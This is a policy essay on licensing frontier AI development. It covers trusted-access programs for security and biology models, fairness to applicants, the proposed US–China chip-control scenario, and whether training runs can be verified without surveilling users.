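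In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten), the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that the best open models will last, with or without a ban. He writes that the most recent ones cost more than $100 million to train, and asks whether anyone would give away a model that cost $10 billion. If nobody would, a ban would do little harm to startups but also little for safety.

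### Exemptions and the price of training

Advocates of licensing reply that small developers would be exempt. A startup that trains a model for $5 million would be far below Salvador's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic's plan exempts companies with modest revenue and research spending. This is a good answer for most of the industry. If lawmakers had written the GDPR's exemptions this way, many small app makers would presumably have stayed in business.

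The exemption helps less when a company is trying to catch up. Larkspur, with $600 million in revenue, is just over Anthropic's $500 million threshold, and it would bear the full cost of compliance as it became a serious rival to Bellwether. Howard similarly objects that licensing would apply to anyone trying to match or beat the best existing model. An exemption for small developers also wouldn't help the legal-contracts startup if the law stopped larger companies from releasing weights.

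Thresholds also go out of date. As chips get cheaper, smaller developers will be able to reach 10²⁶ operations, while better algorithms will let others build equally capable models with fewer operations. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that a law can therefore cover too much or too little, and recommends updating the thresholds. Updating is sensible, but it gives companies a reason to keep lobbying, since a new threshold could bring a competitor under the law.

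A second reply is that the cost of training already excludes nearly everyone. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier put the computing cost of a competitive language model at more than $100 million per training run. By late 2025 the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). If Larkspur has to spend $1 billion on a training run, a $30 million license adds only 3 percent to the cost.

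This reply is persuasive about fees but less so about permission. Larkspur can raise money from investors, and training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, but neither helps if an official refuses it a license.

People who care about practical equality might do more good by paying for access than by fighting licenses. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the federal government to develop AI models that any small business or nonprofit can use. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that frontier research has outgrown any single university, and proposes a shared research center with enough computing power to compete. A country could adopt either plan whether or not it licensed private developers.

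### Would an unregulated race be worse?

Alexander also argues that leaving AI companies alone would concentrate power more than regulating them would. If people keep control of AI and the race continues, he expects one company to win, much as Google won internet search. But this winner might collect the income that now goes to the world's workers. Its government would then share the power or try to seize it.

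Howard described the same process in 2023, writing that companies would use better AI to build better AI and pull away from everyone else. He concluded that governments should not make this worse by licensing the leaders, while Alexander concludes that governments should hold the leaders back so others can catch up. It is not yet clear from the evidence who is right. Kimi K3 was only months behind the best closed models, so no company had an unbeatable lead in July 2026. That could change if AI takes over most AI research.

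Alexander was defending *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario to which he contributed some writing. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States and China would jointly control AI chips, and existing companies would keep training models below a shared capability limit that rises over time. After 2030, the two governments would also stop companies from training new open-weight models.

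To offset that ban, Plan A would make companies share their methods, which the *AI 2040 transparency plan* calls "total research transparency." Nearly all the algorithms, code and documentation behind frontier models would be public, while the weights and much of the training data would stay in secure data centers. Larkspur could use Bellwether's techniques to train a comparable model, so Bellwether could no longer rely on secrecy to stay ahead. Outside experts could also check what companies told regulators, which would make capture harder. The AI Futures Project forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power.

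Sharing algorithms only partly substitutes for sharing weights, because anyone who starts from an algorithm instead of a finished model's weights still has to pay for training. Plan A's very rough guess is that only about two-thirds of progress in algorithms would spread to outsiders, since some of it depends on huge datasets. The plan would let anyone buy computing time inside the research data centers and experiment on unfinished models, which would help academics. Even so, it would do more to narrow the gaps among large companies and countries than to help a three-person startup.

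Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government would ban open weights and never require companies to share their algorithms. That seems quite likely, because a ban would help the leading American companies, while compulsory sharing would remove their main advantage. The plan's designers expect those companies and much of the executive branch to oppose compulsory sharing. When the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and warned that "open source is not open season on American IP," as Stout reports. An administration that reacts this way to copying is unlikely to order Anthropic to publish its methods.

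The AI Futures Project has not made sharing a condition of the plan. In the discussion of *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, one of its authors wrote that total research transparency is not "load bearing" and that weaker versions would also fit. This flexibility may help in negotiations, but it also makes the sharing requirement easier to drop. A reader of the critical review *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argued more generally that for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar one that keeps power with the governments and companies in charge, and that they would have good reason to choose that one. A Plan A author replied that this objection applies to the alternatives too, and that several governments sharing control would still be far better than one dictator.

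The same author said Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights. Another reader objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics. The author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but thought better defenses might prevent the worst outcomes. A government that took that risk seriously would probably drop the sharing requirement long before it dropped the ban.

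## Is it fair to give the strongest models only to approved users?

Most people will never train a frontier model, so they have more at stake in who may use one than in who may train one. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered their least restricted models for cybersecurity and biology only to customers they had vetted. This practice is called trusted access, and no statute requires it.

Companies vet people because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask how to break into the same server, one to confirm that it needs fixing and the other to steal records. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI therefore argues that access to cyber tools should depend on who is using them and how. Filters work even less well in biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological design will do. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman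 and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions vouch for users, a plan modeled on banks' identity checks against money laundering.

### How to get on a list

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can pay for Fable 5.2, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that its safeguards send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Mythos 5.2 is for customers who pass a check, either through a program for life scientists or through one for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels:

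| Level | Who may apply | What they must show | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access, for finding and fixing flaws | Organizations and individuals | Identity, a description of the work, and secure accounts | Two days |
| Red Team Access, for authorized practice attacks | Organizations only, with up to 75 users | Also proof of expertise, background checks, and control over devices and networks | Two weeks, but currently longer |
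| Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids | Organizations only, with up to 25 users | Also authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access doesn't allow | None |

An applicant whom Anthropic refuses can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. The published rules include no way to appeal to anyone else. In an October version of the page, Anthropic said it might refuse an organization whose main business was not defensive, that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, or that operated where a government could force it to share its access. The current page omits these reasons, so new applicants have less information about why they might be refused.

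OpenAI's security program, Daybreak, has a lower level called Blue and a higher one called Red. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but they also need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI generally offers Red only to organizations. Blue makes some older models less likely to refuse security work, but not GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher can therefore apply for Mythos 5.2 but not for a less restricted version of OpenAI's best model.

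OpenAI sometimes lets people retry a failed identity check. If they still fail, OpenAI warns that its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Two complaints on the company's forum describe failed checks, though each gives mainly the customer's side. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher could not get approved, even though Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly and OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user had used Daybreak Blue for more than a month before a technical error at OpenAI removed their access. Support staff told the user to reapply, and the new check found the user ineligible.

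The rules for biology are stricter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organizations, which must show that the research fits their mission and name someone to watch for misuse by insiders. OpenAI may suspend their access without a refund "in its sole discretion."

### The same rules, or a real chance?

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of equal opportunity. *Formal equality* means the same rules apply to everyone. *Fair opportunity* also requires that people with similar ability and motivation have a similar chance of success, whatever their starting position. John Rawls made fair opportunity central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he applied it to jobs and public offices.

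In 1962, Bernard Williams illustrated how a reform can achieve formal equality and still leave most people with no real chance. In an imaginary society, warriors have great prestige and have always come from rich families. Reformers open the job to anyone who does well in a test of strength. The rich still win nearly every place, because everyone else is undernourished.

Access lists can fail in either way. The table compares three imaginary applicants who would all use a model to find flaws in software: an independent American security researcher, a small hospital in Ohio, and a university in Nairobi. Its last two columns cover the government's restrictions of June 2026: the letter that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models, and the White House's list of the first users of GPT-5.6.

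| Applicant | Anthropic's cyber program | OpenAI's Daybreak | Letter of June 12 | First GPT-5.6 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | May apply for the lowest level | May apply for the lower level | Not barred | No way to apply |
| Hospital in Ohio | May apply for any level | May apply for either level | Not barred, except for foreign staff | No way to apply |
| University in Nairobi | May apply, but Kenya's laws may affect the decision | May apply only if OpenAI offers Daybreak in Kenya | Barred | No way to apply |

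Independent researchers can't apply for the higher levels of access, however skilled they are. One way around this is to start a company. A testing firm can prove its expertise to Anthropic with a recent public credit for finding a software flaw, if the credit is in the firm's own name. It must still have background checks and company-controlled devices, which are odd requirements for a business with one employee. Anthropic has some reason to prefer organizations, since a company has colleagues who might notice misuse and more to lose if they don't. But that seems a better reason to ask individuals for extra evidence than to exclude them all.

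The same rules apply to the hospital as to other applicants, but it may still lack a fair opportunity. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and forbid long-lived access keys, which may be hard for a hospital with two overworked technicians. Anthropic also keeps records of what most users in the program do, which a hospital might not be able to allow if the records include patient data. Money and simpler products would probably help this hospital more than a change in the rules. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidies to critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, but doesn't guarantee them to every applicant. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could have Mythos scan their code for flaws without getting direct access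 to the model.

The Nairobi university did worst under the June letter, which made nationality decisive regardless of whether a foreigner was competent, careful or connected to a hostile army. A researcher can't change nationality the way they can buy a security key or earn a certificate. The private programs at least let some foreign applicants make a case. But OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and a university can't change a law that lets its government demand access. The risk of such a demand may be real, so a refusal could be reasonable even when it leaves a qualified applicant with no chance.

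The GPT-5.6 list did badly on both kinds of equality. It had no application process or published criteria, so there were no common rules to meet and outsiders could not improve their chances. The government's restrictions also covered the whole model, so a Kenyan lecturer who wanted Fable for teaching poetry lost it along with everyone else. Under the private programs, the lecturer can use Fable 5.2 for poetry without applying.

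### The laundries of San Francisco

A rule that looks equal can hide discrimination if it leaves the decision to an official's judgment. In 1880 San Francisco made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without the consent of the board of supervisors. The rule didn't mention race, and fire was a serious danger in a city built largely of wood. But about 310 of the city's 320 laundries were wooden, so nearly every owner needed consent, and the law set no standard for giving it.

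Chinese immigrants owned about 240 of those laundries. Yick Wo had run one for 22 years, and the fire wardens and the health officer had both certified it. He and about 200 other Chinese owners asked the board for consent, and the board refused them all. It approved about 80 owners who were not Chinese and refused only one. Yick Wo kept working, and the city jailed him when he didn't pay a $10 fine.

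The Supreme Court ordered his release in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). It held that the law seemed fair but that the city had applied it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand." The Court could find no reason for the refusals except hostility to the owners' race and nationality. It also held that the Fourteenth Amendment guarantees equal protection to every person within a state's jurisdiction, including noncitizens.

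The laundry owners could prove discrimination because they knew who had applied and what the board had decided. Someone whom OpenAI refuses usually knows only their own result. If a company or agency published how many applicants it approved and refused, by country and type of applicant, outsiders could look for a similar pattern. No such comparison was possible for the GPT-5.6 list because nobody had applied.

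*Yick Wo* has limits as a precedent. Since 1976 the Court has generally required proof that officials meant to discriminate, and few cases produce figures as lopsided as San Francisco's. A licensing agency that mostly approved large American organizations would not violate equal protection for that reason alone.

The federal government also has more freedom than a city to treat foreigners differently. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), five Chinese residents of San Francisco challenged a Civil Service Commission rule that barred noncitizens from most federal jobs. The Court struck down the rule 5–4, mainly because foreign policy was not the commission's business. It assumed that Congress or the President could justify the same rule, and President Ford imposed such a rule within months. The Commerce Department would have a better argument than the commission, because export control is part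 of its job. A foreign engineer living in California could at least challenge a letter like the one in June in court, but a university in Nairobi almost certainly could not.

### Explosives, germs and medicines

Supporters of trusted access can point out that governments already reserve many dangerous things for qualified people. But applicants get better treatment under some of those government systems than under the AI lists.

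An American who wants to buy commercial explosives generally needs a federal license or permit. By law, the government must decide within 90 days and approve anyone who meets the listed conditions. If it refuses, the applicant gets written reasons and can demand a hearing, then go to court. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises any of these protections to people who apply for its strongest models. The precedent supports restricting access by qualification, but not refusing applicants without explanation.

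The rules on dangerous germs do bar nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. But that list has only a few countries, while the June letter covered every country.

Prescription drugs work differently, because only the doctor has to qualify and the patient still benefits. Anthropic allows something similar for security work. An approved firm can run Mythos on a client's software and hand over a report or a repaired program, but the client never instructs the model or sees its raw answers. This could suit the Ohio hospital if it can pay the firm. It would not help the independent researcher, who wants to do the work, or a student who wants to learn how.

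A general-purpose model also has far more uses than dynamite, so people lose more when the whole model is withheld. Restricting only one subject avoids much of this problem, but it still affects honest people. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced discounted plans for academic laboratories. Fable would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, however, so biologists and chemists had to use the weaker Opus models.

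### Who benefits from a head start?

Giving a model only to approved users can also protect everyone else. If the makers of a popular browser get a powerful model first, they can find and repair flaws before criminals have the same help, which makes everyone who uses the browser safer. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April only about 40 organizations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to reach many more defenders. If Anthropic could vet only a few organizations, it made sense to start with the companies whose software billions of people use.

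This argument resembles Rawls's view that inequalities of income can be just if they benefit the people who have least. But Rawls gave fair opportunity priority over such benefits, so he would still ask why a qualified researcher could not join the defenders, even if the researcher's own browser had become safer.

The protection is also uneven. A browser fix helps people who install it, but not the Ohio hospital that relies on a custom scheduling program no large company examines. The argument for restricting access weakens over time, because once attackers can download a model of similar strength, keeping defenders off the list leaves them with worse tools than their attackers.

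Access lists may widen the gap between rich and poor countries for the same reason. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records an expansion of Project Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries. That was a large improvement on 40 organizations, but it probably left most countries without a member. A bank or ministry in a poorer country is likely to have fewer security staff and older software, so it may need the help more. It may also have more trouble proving that it is trustworthy, because examiners in San Francisco are less likely to recognize its certificates or know anyone who can vouch for it. Feldman and colleagues' plan to rely on research institutions could have this problem too, depending on which institutions count.

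The case against wider access is strongest where a government could seize what a local institution receives. But a company can often provide a model's benefits without giving up control of it. Approved security firms could examine a Kenyan hospital's software and send back repairs, much as they would for the hospital in Ohio. Scientists in Nairobi would still depend on foreigners for the most advanced work.

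### A public system of tiers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers of access, with public or independent bodies deciding who can use which models. The first tier, for learning, would contain deliberately limited models that anyone could download and use anonymously. Users of the second tier, for research and development, would have to register and prove their identity, with stricter checks for stronger models. The third tier would contain frontier models, which only vetted organizations could use, and the provider would log what they did.

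Examiners would score each system from 1 to 3 on capability, on autonomy, on the consequences of failure in its field, and on its intended use and safety record. The system would go into the highest tier that any score indicated:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Suppose an assistant scores 2 for capability, 3 for autonomy because it can manage a shop's orders for weeks without supervision, and 1 and 2 on the other measures. The formula puts it in the third tier, since one high score is enough to exclude the public. This rule guards against missing a danger, but a shopkeeper might need vetting to use an assistant less capable than a chatbot that is free to everyone.

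Toh and Jain also measure access with a number, X, which runs from 0 (nobody can use the system) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). X may not exceed a cap that falls as the system becomes more capable, more autonomous or more consequential, and rises with evidence of safety. They give no formula for the cap. If a regulator set it at 0.2, it could admit the most careful applicants from every country or only large American companies, and either list might come to 0.2. X measures how widely access extends, not whom the rules leave out, so it can't be used to distinguish a fair list from an unfair one.

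Of the three applicants, the independent researcher could not get into the third tier without joining an organization. The hospital might qualify, since the third tier is partly for critical infrastructure. The Nairobi university's chances would depend on its own country, because national AI safety institutes would run the system within their borders, and many countries don't have one. An international body would publish common standards, but Toh and Jain don't explain who would examine applicants in a country with no institute, or how anyone could appeal. They concede that restricting frontier access "concentrates capability in fewer hands." They think a broad second tier and access for vetted researchers would reduce this concentration but not eliminate it.

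### Does it matter who keeps the list?

Some people who would object to a government list of approved users see nothing wrong with a private one. A company built the model and has an interest in who uses it, so it may refuse a user as a bank may refuse a customer. It cannot fine or jail anyone for going to a competitor. The researcher whom OpenAI refused, for example, was already using Claude. A law that required users to be licensed could deny a rejected applicant legal access to every company's strongest models.

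American law reflects this distinction. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restrains governments, so a company that treated applicants as San Francisco treated laundry owners would not violate it. But a federal civil-rights law from 1866 forbids racial discrimination in private contracts, although courts disagree about whether it also forbids private discrimination against noncitizens.

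But the objection to arbitrary power doesn't depend entirely on who holds it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person is kind and never does. An employer or a husband can have this power as well as a king. On this view, a security researcher whose livelihood depends on an AI company's "sole discretion" has a real complaint. The complaint is more serious when the researcher has few alternatives. Innkeepers and railroads once had a legal duty to serve any traveler who could pay, partly because a traveler turned away at night might have nowhere else to go. Two or three companies sell the strongest models for security work, and if they rely on similar identity checks, a person who fails one may fail them all.

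The line between private and public lists has also become less clear. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government." A rejected applicant may not know whether the company or an official made the decision. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about patients in private nursing homes, the Supreme Court held that a government is normally responsible for a private decision only if the government coerced or significantly encouraged it. To show this, an applicant would need evidence of what officials and the company had discussed, and neither has much reason to disclose it.

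The objection is therefore weaker against a company acting alone than against a government, as long as customers can go elsewhere. A list that a company keeps with officials' help may be harder to challenge than an open government license, because a rejected applicant may not know who made the decision. Yick Wo knew whom to sue because San Francisco's supervisors made their own decisions.

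## Can AI licensing be enforced without mass surveillance?

Licenses and access lists do little good if people can train a comparable model in secret. To enforce a licensing law, officials would need a way to find unlicensed training. Critics fear that this would mean watching ordinary computing, because training a model is just a large amount of arithmetic, which every computer does.

Critics have warned about surveillance since the current licensing proposals first appeared. In 2023 Adam Thierer warned that stopping people from training frontier models without a permit would take "Orwellian" surveillance, according to TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*. Thierer also doubted that China would follow the same rules. Jeremy Howard also objected to surveillance of AI development in an essay that year.

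Some critics go further and argue that the controls could themselves cause a catastrophe. Uranium, which advocates often compare to AI chips and governments already track closely, has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can follow it without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips have many more uses, and these critics know of no way to identify the dangerous ones without invading everyone else's privacy. Whoever ran a strict enough system would have great power over the economy, and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. This worry is serious for a system that checks every use of a chip, but it applies much less to a rule that only requires the largest data centers to register.

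### Plan A's chip rules

Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, contains one of the most detailed enforcement systems so far. It assumes that each government will cheat if it can. Astral Codex Ten explains that the two governments would start with new chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. The factories could sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries would check the sales. Officials would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centers that use as much electricity as a small city, and sales records would help trace the rest. Nearly all the chips would end up in registered data centers open to both countries' inspectors. Either government could eventually halt the chips remotely.

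In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends these rules by comparing them to US regulation of controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Alexander, a doctor, admits that this means endless forms and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and people who don't make, sell or take these drugs hardly notice the rules. Alexander expects Plan A to move the AI chip industry from about average to about the 95th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation.

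Plan A's rules would be milder than the drug rules in one respect, because a prescription database lists individual patients and the chip register would list only companies. But Alexander's own example of harmful enforcement, the ban on cocaine, led to no-knock raids and street searches. Officials can regulate Xanax more gently, largely because a few known factories make it, whereas cocaine comes from many hidden producers. Chip rules are likely to stay mild only while training a dangerous model takes equipment that few companies make and few can afford.

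Alexander also argues that the Trump administration quietly adopted similar rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers and independent tests of chips, and that almost nobody objected. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is narrower than this suggests, because it covers exports to China and Macau of chips such as Nvidia's H200. The bureau used to presume it would refuse these exports, and now considers them case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. The buyer must screen its own customers, the exporter must list remote users from eight places including China, Iran and Russia, and an American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that the conditions limit transfers of model weights. Alexander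 mentions that the rules were part of a plan to sell chips to China. The rules show that officials can ask for such checks, but Larkspur doesn't have to pass any of them to buy chips for use in Ohio.

### What inspectors would see

How much privacy people lose depends on where the inspectors look.

| Point of control | What inspectors would see | Whose privacy it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Who bought chips, how many, and where they are now | Chipmakers, data-center owners and other large buyers |
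| Data centers | The number of chips, the power supply and the security measures | The operator and its staff |
| Training runs | The number of operations, and perhaps the code and data | The developer, and people whose information is in the data |
| User conversations | Questions and answers, unless the system conceals them | Everyone who uses a model running there |

Officials might be able to enforce a license for large training runs without seeing what customers ask a model. Suppose an AI company, Larkspur, needs permission for any run above 10²⁶ operations. Officials could learn from sales records how many chips it owned, and an inspector could visit the building. A data center of that size is also hard to hide. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that officials can find one from its power use or from satellite pictures. None of these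 methods reveals what any customer asked Larkspur's model.

Customers' conversations become relevant to inspectors because the same chips can train a new model or answer questions with an old one. If Larkspur claims that all its chips are answering customers' questions, an inspector may want proof. Engineers have proposed recording the traffic between chips and making the company reproduce a sample of it. If the chips were answering questions, running the same model on the same question should give the same answer.

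*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a way to do this without showing inspectors the conversations. Larkspur would keep the records and hand over only signed hashes (short codes) of them. An inspector can't work out a question from its hash, but can use the hash to detect any later change to the record. The inspector would choose some records at random, and Larkspur would enter them into a sealed computer. The computer would report only the kind of result agreed in advance, such as whether the answers matched.

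The sample can be small. If Larkspur had faked 10 percent of its records to cover up secret training, each record chosen would have a 90 percent chance of looking genuine. The chance that 100 records would all look genuine is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, whether Larkspur has a million records or a billion. If only 0.1 percent were fake, the inspector would need about 3,000 records for a 95 percent chance of finding one. So officials could catch a large violation without reading everybody's messages.

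This method still has drawbacks for users. Larkspur would have to store conversations until the check was over, so it could not promise to delete them immediately. Users would also have to trust that the sealed computer revealed only what it should. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes the same equipment as a "versatile platform" that could also check whether a data center ran only whitelisted models and avoided blacklisted uses. A government that installed the equipment to catch secret training could later blacklist a subject it disliked.

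Plan A tries to protect consumers through "zero data retention," under which AI providers do not store consumers' conversations. The critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds this protection thin. Strict zero retention would cover computing power equivalent to at most 100,000 high-end Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. A weaker version would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have neither. At those limits, the strict version would cover about a millionth of the total. The review adds that Plan A has elaborate measures to stop either country from quitting the deal, but nothing similar to make them keep their privacy promises.

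One of Plan A's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies in fewer countries would control the best AI. The author also said the plan could work with far more zero data retention. Another reader pointed out that the US government can already, in theory, access conversations with closed models, and with open models on rented servers. A third reader answered that officials now generally have to give the company a reason, while Plan A would give them direct access through the hardware. That seems right, and the difference matters more if businesses and political campaigns come to do most of their work with AI, as Plan A expects.

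Alexander also thinks people underestimate how much monitoring already happens. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided against it. So a private company can already read messages that its users may think are confidential. That is a poor argument for giving governments the same access, though it is a good one for zero retention.

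### Could someone hide a training run?

Officials can leave small computers alone only if nobody can train a frontier model on them. Alexander writes that the largest decentralized training run so far, which linked chips in different places over the internet, reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) also reports that the largest models trained this way used about one-thousandth as much computation as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

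The gap between decentralized and frontier training runs is closing, however. The computation used in decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while for frontier runs it has recently grown fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that the two would meet in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that decentralized projects can get enough chips to catch up this decade. They could cross a fixed legal threshold much sooner. The largest had used about 6 × 10²³ operations by December 2025, and at 20-fold annual growth a project would pass Salvador's threshold of 10²⁶ in under two years. So far these projects have recruited participants openly, and a regulator could find them by reading their websites.

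Alexander also reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. Epoch AI's figures suggest a similar conclusion, though they do not confirm that exact range. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, used people's spare computing power for protein research. At its peak, it had less than a hundredth of the speed of a leading AI data center in 2025. A government might be able to commandeer enough devices, but it could hardly do so in secret. For now, officials have no good reason to inspect people's laptops to enforce a license on frontier training.

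The harder cases are computing setups larger than a laptop but smaller than a giant data center. Rahman finds that a wealthy developer could split a large training run among sites that are each too small to register. Rahman then rates countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden innocent people. Monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little, since most of it is encrypted. Limits on internet speed would hamper private groups but also burden everyone else. Rahman recommends against both, which is fairly good news for privacy.

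The measures Rahman recommends include a chip registry, inspections at short notice and rewards for whistleblowers, which all put little burden on bystanders. A secret network of many sites needs a large staff to install and maintain it, and any employee might report it. The Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips. These methods are weaker against a foreign government because its employees are much harder to reach through an American whistleblower program.

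A registry also helps only if officials know where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, despite the export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power. Plan A's designers expect the two governments to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips under their system. The remaining 1.5 percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in late 2025 would still be about 236,000, nearly as many as in one of the largest data centers of the time. The smuggling figures aren't quite a fair test of Plan A, because China had no reason to help the United States find those chips. But they show how many chips can evade a license requirement when nobody tracks them after the sale.

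Tracking a chip need not reveal much about people. In one proposal that Rahman describes, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. This would work only on chips built or updated for it, which excludes many already in use. Officials would learn where a data center's equipment was but not what customers did with it, although the same feature in a home computer would track its owner.

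### Turning chips off remotely

Plan A's remote shutdown would let officials control chips as well as locate them. Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, warns of function creep, in which a technology's use spreads beyond its original purpose. For example, police departments have introduced facial recognition to find missing children and soon used it for mass surveillance. A government that could shut down chips might do so to stop any computing it found inconvenient, or to help a favored company by disabling its competitors' chips.

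The events of June 2026 suggest why a remote switch would matter. The Commerce Department had to order Anthropic to restrict its models, so the company could have refused and asked a judge to intervene. With a remote switch, officials could shut off the chips first, and the company would have to sue afterward. The shutdown would also affect anyone else who relied on the same chips, such as a hospital or a newspaper.

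Each country could do enormous damage to the other. The critical review of Plan A points out that China might gain from shutting down both countries' chips if its economy depended on them less, whatever AI was doing. The review also rates the arrangement below nuclear deterrence because radar can detect a missile launch, while experts would disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous enough to justify a shutdown. Plan A has no settled procedure for resolving such disputes. One of Plan A's authors replied that governments would have to handle them case by case, which would still be better than the current situation, and invited critics to suggest something better.

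An American licensing law would not need remote shutdown. Plan A includes it because two rival governments cannot rely on each other's courts. If Larkspur trained a model without a license, an American judge could order Larkspur to stop, and officers could enter the building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that even for international AI agreements, countries could check compliance with many of them without speculative advances in technology, and with existing hardware for some.

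Ammann and Dalrymple are more optimistic about building controls into chips, and argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that the hardware could enforce specific limits while preserving privacy. A chip that blocked one forbidden use would be less open to abuse than one that officials could turn off at will. But the owner would still need to know what the limits were and who could change them.

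### When smaller computers are enough

The strongest reason to expect more surveillance is that training keeps getting cheaper. Alexander accepts this in introducing Plan A. He writes that once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, neither country in the deal could be sure that the other was keeping it, and that stopping the fall in training costs entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions." Plan A aims to finish making AI safe before that happens, and Alexander thinks there are a few decades at most to do it.

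The cost of training a powerful AI model could fall sharply. Rahman cites estimates that AI chips provide 37 percent more computation per dollar each year, and that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training a model of a given quality to about a quarter each year, so a model that costs $100 million today would cost roughly $100,000 in five years. Rahman also considers a strict treaty that slows the annual gains to 6 percent for chips and 50 percent for algorithms, in which case the same drop would take about 15 years. Such trends may not last, but a licensing system that needs only light enforcement today could need much more within a decade.

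Consumer devices might eventually be affected too. Plan A would tax them or redesign their chips to prevent AI training if global production approached twice its current level, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at present growth rates. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a license to own a laptop. But the owner of a redesigned laptop would lose the ability to train a model on it, perhaps without knowing.

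The boundary between consumer and industrial chips is already unclear. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* warns that chip designers can find ways around almost any technical definition. It advises the government to keep the distinction for now, because nobody has proposed a better one.

How much surveillance licensing would require depends mostly on how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. If it takes a data center worth billions of dollars, inspectors can visit a limited number of buildings and ignore everyone else. If a model that costs $100,000 to train could help someone make a biological weapon, a government determined to prevent its training would have to watch thousands of small companies and laboratories. In that case, the government might do better to spend the money on vaccines and disease monitoring, and accept that some people would train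 such models. Regulators could track changes in training costs by estimating each year what it would cost to reproduce the previous year's best models.

It also matters whether inspectors can check a working data center without seeing customers' conversations. Plan A estimates that the necessary equipment could be ready in one to two years. Larkspur could test it by hiding a small training run among its ordinary work, while independent experts tried to recover private messages from the data the inspectors received. If the inspectors missed the run or the experts recovered the messages, that would be a good reason to limit enforcement to chip sales and buildings.

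## How great a danger justifies requiring permission in advance?

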